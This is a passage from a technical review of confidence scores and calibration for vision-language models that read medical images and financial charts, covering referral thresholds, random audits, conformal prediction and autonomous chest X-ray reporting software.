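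Xiao and colleagues trained on 12,000 visual reasoning problems and tested on 13 benchmarks, mostly mathematics, diagrams and general knowledge. None of the benchmarks was devoted to medical images. For Qwen3-VL-4B, calibration error fell from 0.421 to 0.098 and AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.763. The strongest rival method reached a calibration error of 0.167 and an AUROC of 0.694. Accuracy also rose, from 52% to 73%, so the AUROC figures before and after training are based on different sets of errors.

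They also removed the images from DynaMath, a set of mathematics problems with figures. The original model's average confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.70, and the trained model's fell from 0.83 to 0.22. That is a large improvement on the failure that *Mirage* describes, but the test doesn't show what happens when an image contradicts the prior.

The most relevant evidence on that question is a manual review of 1,000 responses. Among the wrong answers with an overall confidence above 0.40, the most common problem was visual hallucination, where the model saw something that wasn't there or misread what was. The rest came from flawed reasoning or from shortcuts, where the prior overrode the evidence in the image and the model reported high confidence in its reasoning. So some prior-driven errors stay confident after training. The harmonic mean helps only if the visual score is low, but a model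 can describe an image correctly and then answer from its prior. The 0.40 cutoff is low, so the review doesn't show how many of these errors would pass a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9.

Xie and colleagues retrained VL-Calibration on SLAKE with their two small models. It ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen and 0.85 for MedGemma, but scored only 0.50 and 0.58 on the strict swap test. These results may understate the method, because they come from a rival team that used much less training data. Still, they show that a confidence signal can have a decent AUROC and barely respond when the image changes.

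### Confidence in a radiology report

A report contains many claims, so a single score for all of them may not be enough. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, trained MedGemma-4B to write a chest X-ray report with either one confidence score at the end or one after each sentence. They call the method ConRad. For the whole report, the reward is

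$$R = 100\left[s \ln \hat{p} + (1-s)\ln(1-\hat{p})\right]$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the stated confidence and $s$ is the report's GREEN score, a measure from 0 to 1 in which a language model compares the report with the radiologist's. The reward is highest when $\hat{p}$ equals $s$. For a report with $s = 0.3$, a confidence of 0.3 earns −61 and a confidence of 0.9 earns −164. The sentence version replaces $s$ with 1 if the radiologist's report supports the sentence and 0 if it doesn't, then averages over the sentences. Training updates only the confidence tokens, to leave the model's reporting ability alone.

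The researchers trained on 3,000 MIMIC-CXR cases for the report version and 1,500 for the sentence version.

| Version | Measure | Before training | ConRad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole report | Calibration error | 0.642 | 0.106 |
| Whole report | Correlation with GREEN | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Each sentence | Calibration error | 0.438 | 0.239 |
| Each sentence | AUROC | 0.558 | 0.633 |

A probe on MedGemma's internal vectors came close on whole reports, with a calibration error of 0.121 and a correlation of 0.37. The probe also avoids a drop in report quality. Asking MedGemma for a confidence score lowered the average GREEN score of its reports from 0.283 to 0.257, even before training.

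The sentence scores are too weak to justify accepting sentences automatically. The radiologist's report supported 42% of all 6,317 sentences, 56% of the 2,106 with a confidence of 0.8 or more, and 64% of the 53 with full confidence. Three raters also judged 50 reports. ConRad's score separated the reports in which they accepted every sentence from the others with an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.49 before training.

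Bani-Harouni and colleagues did not test prior-driven errors separately, and the reward alone doesn't remove them. If 98% of films are clear, a model that can't tell the films apart earns the best average reward by giving every "no pneumothorax" a confidence of 0.98. A finding the report omits has no sentence score, although the omission lowers the GREEN score of the whole report.

### Probabilities over a fixed list of answers

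*OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) replaces the written answer with a score for each option. The prompt lists the possible answers, such as "present" and "absent" for a finding. A small added network scores the model's internal vector at each option, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training minimizes cross-entropy against the correct option. Tang and Chen used images from 15 medical datasets and compared this model with the same VLM trained to write its answers as text. They reconstructed the text-trained model's probabilities from the wording of each option.

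| Task | Calibration error, text answers | Calibration error, OmniMed-Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Findings on chest X-rays | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Counting cells | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Estimating a measurement | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The chest X-ray result is the most impressive and relevant one here. Resolution, which measures how far accuracy varies between answers with high and low confidence, fell from 0.0776 to 0.0102. Tang and Chen argue that this drop does no harm in practice because the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, fell from 0.247 to 0.013. But both measures depend on overall accuracy. Resolution can't exceed the accuracy times the error rate, so a value of 0.0776 is possible only if the text model was right at most 92% of the time. Part of the improvement in the curve may therefore come from fewer errors rather than better ranking of answers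 by confidence.

Most findings are absent from most chest films, so "absent" is an easy answer to calibrate. On average across findings, OmniMed-Jev detected 56% of those present, and 60% of those it reported were correct. If one finding in ten were present and these averages held, 8% of its answers would be wrong, and more than half of those errors would be missed findings. The published results pool all findings, so they don't show whether the missed ones had lower confidence than the correct "absent" answers. Tang and Chen also note that they did not test individual classes, individual data sources or outside data. Their comparison can't separate the effect of the answer format from that of the extra supervision that came with it.

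### A new hospital, scanner or patient population

A probe learns how one model's vectors relate to errors on one set of cases. A new scanner can shift the vectors, and a different disease prevalence changes how often each answer is right. Updating the VLM also changes the vectors, so the probe needs retraining even if the patients stay the same.

For Qwen, DualRead's calibration error rose from 0.03 on SLAKE to an average of 0.22 on the six other datasets, while its AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.67. VQA-RAD is the closest match to SLAKE, since it also has short answers about radiology images, and there the AUROC was 0.73 for Qwen and 0.75 for MedGemma. It was only 0.64 and 0.62 on the closed questions in VQA-RAD, and 0.52 and 0.55, barely better than chance, on the multiple-choice chest X-ray questions of ReXVQA.

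These datasets differ from SLAKE in question format and image type as well as in patients, so the figures don't isolate the effect of a new scanner or population. They do show that an AUROC of 0.95 on familiar data is weak evidence of performance elsewhere. Simpler scores dropped less outside SLAKE. For both models, the plain probe beat DualRead on average across the six datasets. On VQA-RAD, agreement among eight sampled answers reached an AUROC of 0.77 for Qwen and 0.74 for MedGemma, about as good as DualRead.

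ConRad's calibration transferred better. After training only on MIMIC-CXR, the model had a calibration error of 0.034 on IU-Xray, compared with 0.310 without that training. Bani-Harouni and colleagues give only calibration error for IU-Xray, so it is unclear how well the score ranks reports from that dataset.

A hospital can refit the temperature on a few hundred local cases, but ranking the answers better requires refitting the probe, which takes many more. If 2% of films show a pneumothorax and the VLM misses 40% of them, a random sample of 1,000 labelled films has about eight misses, too few to train a probe on that error or to measure reliably whether it works. The hospital would have to add films with a confirmed pneumothorax from its archive and compare the scores of wrong and right "no" answers. It would then have to refit the temperature on an ordinary mix of patients, because "no"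 is wrong far more often in the enlarged sample than in practice.

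## Choosing which cases people see when confidence is not enough

Better scores and extra checks catch only some prior-driven errors. A hospital has limited hours for people to read cases, so it has to choose which ones they read, and it should include some that no score or check has flagged.

### Ways to spend 1,000 readings

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a VLM reads 10,000 chest films, of which 200 show a pneumothorax. It finds 120 of these, misses 80 and raises 100 false alarms. It is more confident when it answers "yes" than when it answers "no", as Gemma-4-12B was on brain scans.

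| Answer | Score | Films | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.96 | 220 | 100 |
| No | 0.93 | 8,880 | 50 |
| No | 0.80 | 900 | 30 |

The hospital's radiologists can read 1,000 of these films. When films have the same score, the hospital picks among them at random. It could also use a second model, which disagrees with 40% of the VLM's wrong answers and 9% of its right ones. The table shows what the radiologists find on average under each rule.

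| Rule | Films read | False alarms found | Missed pneumothoraces found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1,000 | 10 | 8 | 162 |
| Lowest confidence first | 1,000 | 0 | 31 | 149 |
| Separate thresholds for "yes" and "no" | 1,000 | 100 | 26 | 54 |
| Any disagreement with the second model | 956 | 40 | 32 | 108 |
| Separate thresholds, with 300 readings kept for a random audit | 1,000 | 100 | 18 | 62 |

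Reading the lowest-scoring films first finds no false alarms because every "yes" scores higher than every "no". Separate thresholds for "yes" and "no" answers fix this by letting the hospital read all 220 "yes" films and use its other 780 readings on the low-scoring "no" films.

A "yes" usually reaches a doctor anyway, because someone has to treat the pneumothorax. A hospital that relies on this can accept every "yes" and use all its readings to check "no" answers. This finds the same 31 misses as reading the cases with the lowest scores first.

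A team that tunes a separate confidence threshold for each answer can't do worse than with a single threshold tuned on the same cases, because it can always set the separate thresholds equal. It can also accept all cases with one answer and refer the rest, which sometimes beats a single threshold. In the recheck by Sabbaghziarani and colleagues on large lesions and clear negatives, accepting a whole class of answers kept more slices at a 20% error limit than the best confidence threshold for three of four models. For Qwen3.6-27B, it kept 65% of slices, compared with 59%. However, a team needs labelled cases for each answer and must reset the thresholds when the disease becomes more or less common.

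Referring every disagreement finds the most misses here, but the hospital can't adjust how many films it refers. Three such checks with independent errors would flag about 25% of the correct answers, or 2,420 films.

No rule in the table finds more than 32 of the 80 misses. Fifty of those 80 have the same score as 8,830 correct "no" answers, so a threshold can't separate them.

### Why some readings should be random

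The error rate among films that a score sends for review is a poor guide to the rate among films it accepts. Under the separate thresholds, 3.3% of the "no" answers that the radiologists read are wrong, compared with 0.6% of the accepted ones. The score is no better a guide, since 0.93 implies that 7% of those answers are wrong. The hospital can learn the actual rate only by reading accepted films.

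A random audit samples accepted films regardless of their scores, so errors that no score or check flags appear in the sample at about the same rate as among all accepted films. Selecting only suspicious films would miss these errors because they look safe.

*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes such an audit for software that reports X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals normally find errors when two readings of an X-ray disagree, but that stops working when only the software reads it. Reports of patient harm can also reveal errors, but Nash and colleagues consider them insufficient because hospitals report few problems with medical devices.

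In the example, keeping 300 readings for the audit leaves eight more errors. The auditor will also make mistakes. Plesner, Müller and colleagues, in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, found that ordinary radiology reports from four Danish hospitals identified 87.2% of abnormal films, judged against two chest radiologists. An auditor who did equally well would overlook about one in eight of the abnormal films the software missed, so the true error rate would be higher than the audit suggests.

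### What 300 clean readings prove

If a share $p$ of accepted films is wrong, the chance that a random sample of $n$ films contains no errors is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 300$, the probability of a clean sample is 0.049. If the true error rate were 1% or more, a clean sample would therefore occur less than 5% of the time, so the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. The limit is approximately $3/n$.

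| Errors found in 300 films | Upper limit on the error rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |

Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean readings. A hospital could collect them in ten months at 300 a month, but the result would describe the current system only if the software, scanners and patients had stayed the same.

The audit can sample groups at different rates, such as one in five emergency films and one in fifty routine films, as long as it chooses films randomly within each group. Each error found among the emergency films then counts as five, and each one among the routine films as fifty.

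### A 1% error rate can hide most of the disease

The audit estimates errors as a share of all accepted films, most of which are clear. Under the separate thresholds, 54 of the 9,000 accepted films (0.6%) are wrong, but those 54 account for 27% of all patients with a pneumothorax.

In a population where 0.5% of films show a pneumothorax, software that calls every film normal is wrong 0.5% of the time. A random audit of 300 of its films has a 22% chance of finding no errors, even though the software misses every pneumothorax.

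To measure the software's miss rate, a hospital has to test it on films that show the disease. If the software detects all of 29 randomly chosen cases, the hospital can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 10%. At a prevalence of 2%, someone would have to read about 1,450 randomly chosen films to find 29 cases, and a 300-film audit would contain only about six.

Using confirmed cases from the archive, such as patients who had a chest drain, takes less work than the random audit, but the result may be too optimistic because patients with obvious disease are more likely to have been diagnosed and treated. The random audit avoids this bias, so it makes sense to do both.

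### Conformal guarantees

An audit measures the error rate after the hospital has chosen a threshold. Conformal prediction works in the other direction, using labelled cases to choose a threshold that keeps errors under a stated bound. It returns a set of plausible answers instead of one. For a limit $\alpha$ of 5%, the usual version works as follows:

1. Collect $n$ labelled films that played no part in training the model.
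2. For each film, take one minus the probability that the model gave the true answer. The result is high when the model found the truth unlikely.
3. Sort these values and take number $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ from the bottom as the threshold. With 199 films, this is the 190th.
4. For a new film, put every answer whose value is at or below the threshold in the set.

Suppose the threshold is 0.70. A film with 93% for "no" and 7% for "yes" has values of 0.07 and 0.93, so its set contains only "no", and the hospital accepts that answer. A film with 60% for one answer and 40% for the other has values of 0.40 and 0.60, so its set contains both answers, and the hospital sends the film to a person.

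The true answer is then in the set at least 95% of the time for any model, however badly calibrated. The only assumption is exchangeability, meaning the new film and the labelled ones are equally likely to have come in any order. A new scanner or a different mix of patients violates this assumption.

The 95% is an average over all films. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) stresses that common classes dominate such an average, and describes a single shared threshold as systematically failing hard and rare classes. If 2% of films show disease, a rule whose sets contain the true answer for 97% of clear films and for none of the diseased films still averages 95.1% (0.98 × 0.97).

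The guarantee also doesn't cover the accepted answers alone. Suppose the prediction sets for 1,000 films have 95% coverage, and 400 sets contain one answer while 600 contain both. A set with both answers always includes the correct one, so all 50 errors are among the 400 accepted films, an error rate of 12.5%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) warns against using single-answer sets to pick reliable cases for this reason, and recommends selective classification instead.

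A separate threshold for each true answer protects the diseased. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) splits the labelled cases by their true class and computes one threshold from each group:

$$P(Y \in C(X) \mid Y = y) \ge 1 - \alpha \quad \text{for each class } y$$

Here $C(X)$ is the set for case $X$, and $Y$ is its true class. With $\alpha = 0.05$, at least 95% of films with a pneumothorax have "yes" in their set, so the hospital accepts a "no" on at most 5% of them. *Radiomics-Based Thyroid Nodule Classification with Label-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses a version of this to sort thyroid ultrasound images into certainly benign, certainly malignant and uncertain. An image can also get an empty set when neither answer fits.

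This protection requires labelled cases of the disease. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) explains that a class with fewer than $1/\alpha - 1$ labelled cases gets an infinite threshold, so every prediction set includes that class. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 labelled films with a pneumothorax, and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99. At 2% prevalence, finding that many would take about 950 and 4,950 randomly chosen films, respectively.

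It can also leave people with nearly all the work. In the invented hospital, a quarter of the films with a pneumothorax get a "no" with a score of 0.93, the same score as thousands of clear films. To keep 95% of the diseased films from being accepted as "no", the rule has to put "yes" in the set for every film with that score. The rule then accepts none of the "no" answers, and a person reads all 9,780 of those films.

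### How much a few hundred labels can certify

A referral rule needs a bound on the error rate among the answers it accepts. *Adapt or Calibrate?*, the study of nine confidence scores on medical image questions (first released in June 2026 as *Calibrated triage, not autonomy*), gets this bound from a method called Learn-then-Test. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried 100 thresholds on labelled questions and computed an upper limit on the error rate for each. Among the thresholds with a limit of 20% or less, they kept the one that accepted the most answers. Trying 100 thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by chance, so each limit had to hold with 99.95% confidence for the final result to hold with 95%.

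Strict limits are hard to certify this way. Even if the audit finds no errors, a threshold needs at least 35 accepted answers to certify a 20% limit and at least 149 to certify a 5% limit.

When the researchers skipped the correction and simply picked the threshold that had at most 20% errors on the labelled questions, the error rate on new questions exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 cases. With the certified threshold, it did so in 1 of 210 cases.

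A hospital can use all its labels to set the threshold, or use half of them to retrain the probe that produces the score. The table shows the share of answers certified at 20% error under each option, with one guarantee covering all five models.

| Questions | Labels | Best score, labels used for the threshold only | Probe retrained on half of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE (radiology) | 1,000 | 11.3% | 37.6% |
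| GMAI-MMBench (mixed medical images) | 2,500 | 5.0% | 9.3% |
| PATH-VQA (pathology) | 2,500 | 0% | 11.4% |

For a single model, retraining can work less well than using the threshold alone. With 500 labelled SLAKE questions, the threshold alone certified 48.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers, compared with 5.1% after retraining. With 1,000 questions, retraining certified 70% of InternVL3.5-14B's answers.

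At a 10% limit, the best figure for a single model was 26.9%. At 5%, the researchers certified nothing in any of 462 combinations of model, score, dataset and number of labels. The limits are illustrative, and accepting one wrong answer in five would be a very loose standard for a hospital.

The certificate covers new questions about images like those in the labelled set. SLAKE has about 12 questions per image, so its test images also appear among the labelled ones. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues treated images, rather than questions, as the independent cases, the 37.6% fell to 30.6%, and nothing could be certified using the scores that required no retraining.

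A certificate also doesn't show that the model used the image. A simple classifier given only the question and its category ranked SLAKE answers better than the original probe, with an AUROC of 0.786 against 0.695, and certified 13.3% of them. It had learned which kinds of question the models tend to get right.

In the most direct test of prior-driven answers, researchers replaced the image in each of 5,000 GMAI-MMBench questions with three unrelated photographs and looked for answers that never changed. P(True) gave these answers slightly lower confidence than the others, but no trained probe did, even after retraining on medical questions. A system can therefore accept answers that ignore the image while keeping its average error rate within the limit.

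### Financial charts and documents

In *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (August 2026), Khanmohammadi, Kaur and colleagues asked how many answers a financial firm could accept without review. They tested the same five open-weight VLMs on three sets of financial questions, one in both English and Chinese, with probes trained only on everyday photographs. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B, the most accurate model on every set, using the best of three scores for each column.

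| Questions | Accuracy | Accepted at 5% error | Accepted at 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts (FinChart-Bench) | 76.5% | 49.6% | 94.4% |
| Documents in English (MME-Finance) | 57.9% | 4.0% | 52.8% |
| Documents in Chinese (MME-Finance) | 56.8% | 0% | 43.7% |
| Mixed finance questions (FinMME) | 48.0% | 10.5% | 31.2% |

These figures are optimistic because each is the largest share of answers that any threshold could have accepted, calculated on the same answers used to measure the error. They are therefore not comparable to the certified medical figures. The 94.4% is also high largely because the model's error rate was 23.5% to begin with, already close to the 20% limit. With one threshold for all five models, the share of answers accepted at 5% error was below 1% on charts, English documents and the mixed questions.

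The researchers conclude that how much a firm can delegate to a model depends mainly on the model's competence. Across 20 combinations of model and question set, the best score's AUROC rose with accuracy (correlation 0.68), so confidence tends to be least useful for the models that make the most errors.

They also claim that BICR, the probe trained with black images, lowers its confidence when a model ignores the chart. They replaced each figure with a random image and selected the answers whose first token stayed the same. On FinMME, BICR's average confidence on these answers was 0.49, and 42% of them were right. But the models were right on 42% of all FinMME answers, so a calibrated score would average about that low across the whole benchmark. The paper doesn't report the average for the remaining answers. The medical study did make that comparison and found no drop.

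### Software that reports normal chest films by itself

Some hospitals and clinics can already let software report chest X-rays that no radiologist reads. One such product is ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, which is specialized software rather than a general VLM. According to Sectra's current product page, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, it signs off studies without abnormal findings and sends all others to a radiologist. Sectra, a Swedish medical imaging company, completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026.

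The threshold decides how sure the software must be that a film is normal. Manufacturers and researchers describe it by sensitivity, the share of abnormal films that still go to a radiologist. Oxipit (2026) claims 99.9% for ChestLink. Published tests of ChestLink come in slightly lower:

- **Danish hospitals:** Plesner, Müller and colleagues, in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, compared ChestLink with radiologists. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* gives the mix of films as 1,100 abnormal and 429 normal. ChestLink's sensitivity was 99.1%. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports that it correctly removed 120 normal films, 7.8% of the total.
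- **Finnish primary care:** Oxipit reports on a preprint with 9,579 films, in which sensitivity was 99.8% and the software recognized 36.4% of the normal films. It missed no critical findings, according to the company.

With a sensitivity of 99.1%, ChestLink called about 10 of the 1,100 abnormal Danish films normal. It reported about 130 films as normal in total, so about 8% of those reports were wrong by the reference standard. In Finland, by the same calculation, it reported about 1,700 films (18%) as normal, and roughly 10 of them (0.6%) were abnormal.

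The effect of the threshold is clearest in the second Danish study, which tested a different commercial product on 1,961 films, of which 1,231 were abnormal. The counts of abnormal films below are calculated from the published sensitivities.

| Sensitivity | Normal films removed | Abnormal films called normal | Share of "normal" reports that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 of 730 | 1 | 0.6% |
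| 99.0% | 344 of 730 | 12 | 3% |
| 98.0% | 385 of 730 | 25 | 6% |

Lowering the sensitivity from 99.0% to 98.0% removes 41 more normal films and doubles the misses. The type of miss also matters. When Plesner and colleagues set the software to the same sensitivity as the ordinary radiology reports, it missed critical findings on 27 films, compared with 14 for the reports. At a sensitivity of 95.4% or more, the software's rate of critical misses was no higher than that of the reports. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), Plesner suggests that radiologists do better because they know the patient's clinical situation.

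The newest evidence comes from five National Health Service (NHS) hospital sites in the United Kingdom. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran Annalise CXR Enterprise on 63,083 films over 12 months, without the results affecting patients' care. The software, from the same maker as the software in the second Danish study, called 12,422 films (20%) normal, with a sensitivity of 97%. Experts reviewed the cases where it disagreed with the radiologist's report and found 31 clinically significant misses.

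Storey and colleagues report a miss rate of 0.05%, which is the 31 misses divided by all 63,083 films. For a hospital that stopped reading the "normal" films, the relevant rate is the share of misses among those films, which is 0.25%, five times as high. The experts reviewed only disagreements between the software and the radiologist, so findings that both missed were not counted. That could matter, since the Danish reports missed 158 of 1,231 abnormal films.

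The error rate among "normal" reports also depends on where the software is used. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* describes Kaunas City Polyclinic using ChestLink for check-ups of employees and drivers. If 1% of the people checked had an abnormal film, the Danish results for ChestLink imply that about one in 3,000 "normal" reports would be wrong, compared with one in 13 in the Danish hospitals.

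Regulators differ on whether to allow autonomous reporting. In the European Union, ChestLink has had a CE mark, which certifies that a product meets safety standards, for autonomous use since 2022. Nash and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that autonomous reporting is illegal in the UK because radiation rules there require a human to sign every report. They propose that regulators, radiologists and patients agree on safety thresholds before any change to the law.

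In the United States, two radiology societies objected to autonomous AI in a joint letter in 2020, according to The Verge's *First autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*. Aidoc (2026) announced in June that the Food and Drug Administration had given a breakthrough designation to its software for drafting chest X-ray reports. The designation speeds up development and review but is not an approval to sell. A clinician still approves each report.

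If the UK allowed autonomous reporting, the random audit that Nash and colleagues propose would have to be large. At the silent trial's rate of one clinically significant miss in 400 "normal" films, an audit of 300 films would find no such misses nearly half the time. A hospital would need to read about 1,200 films to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.
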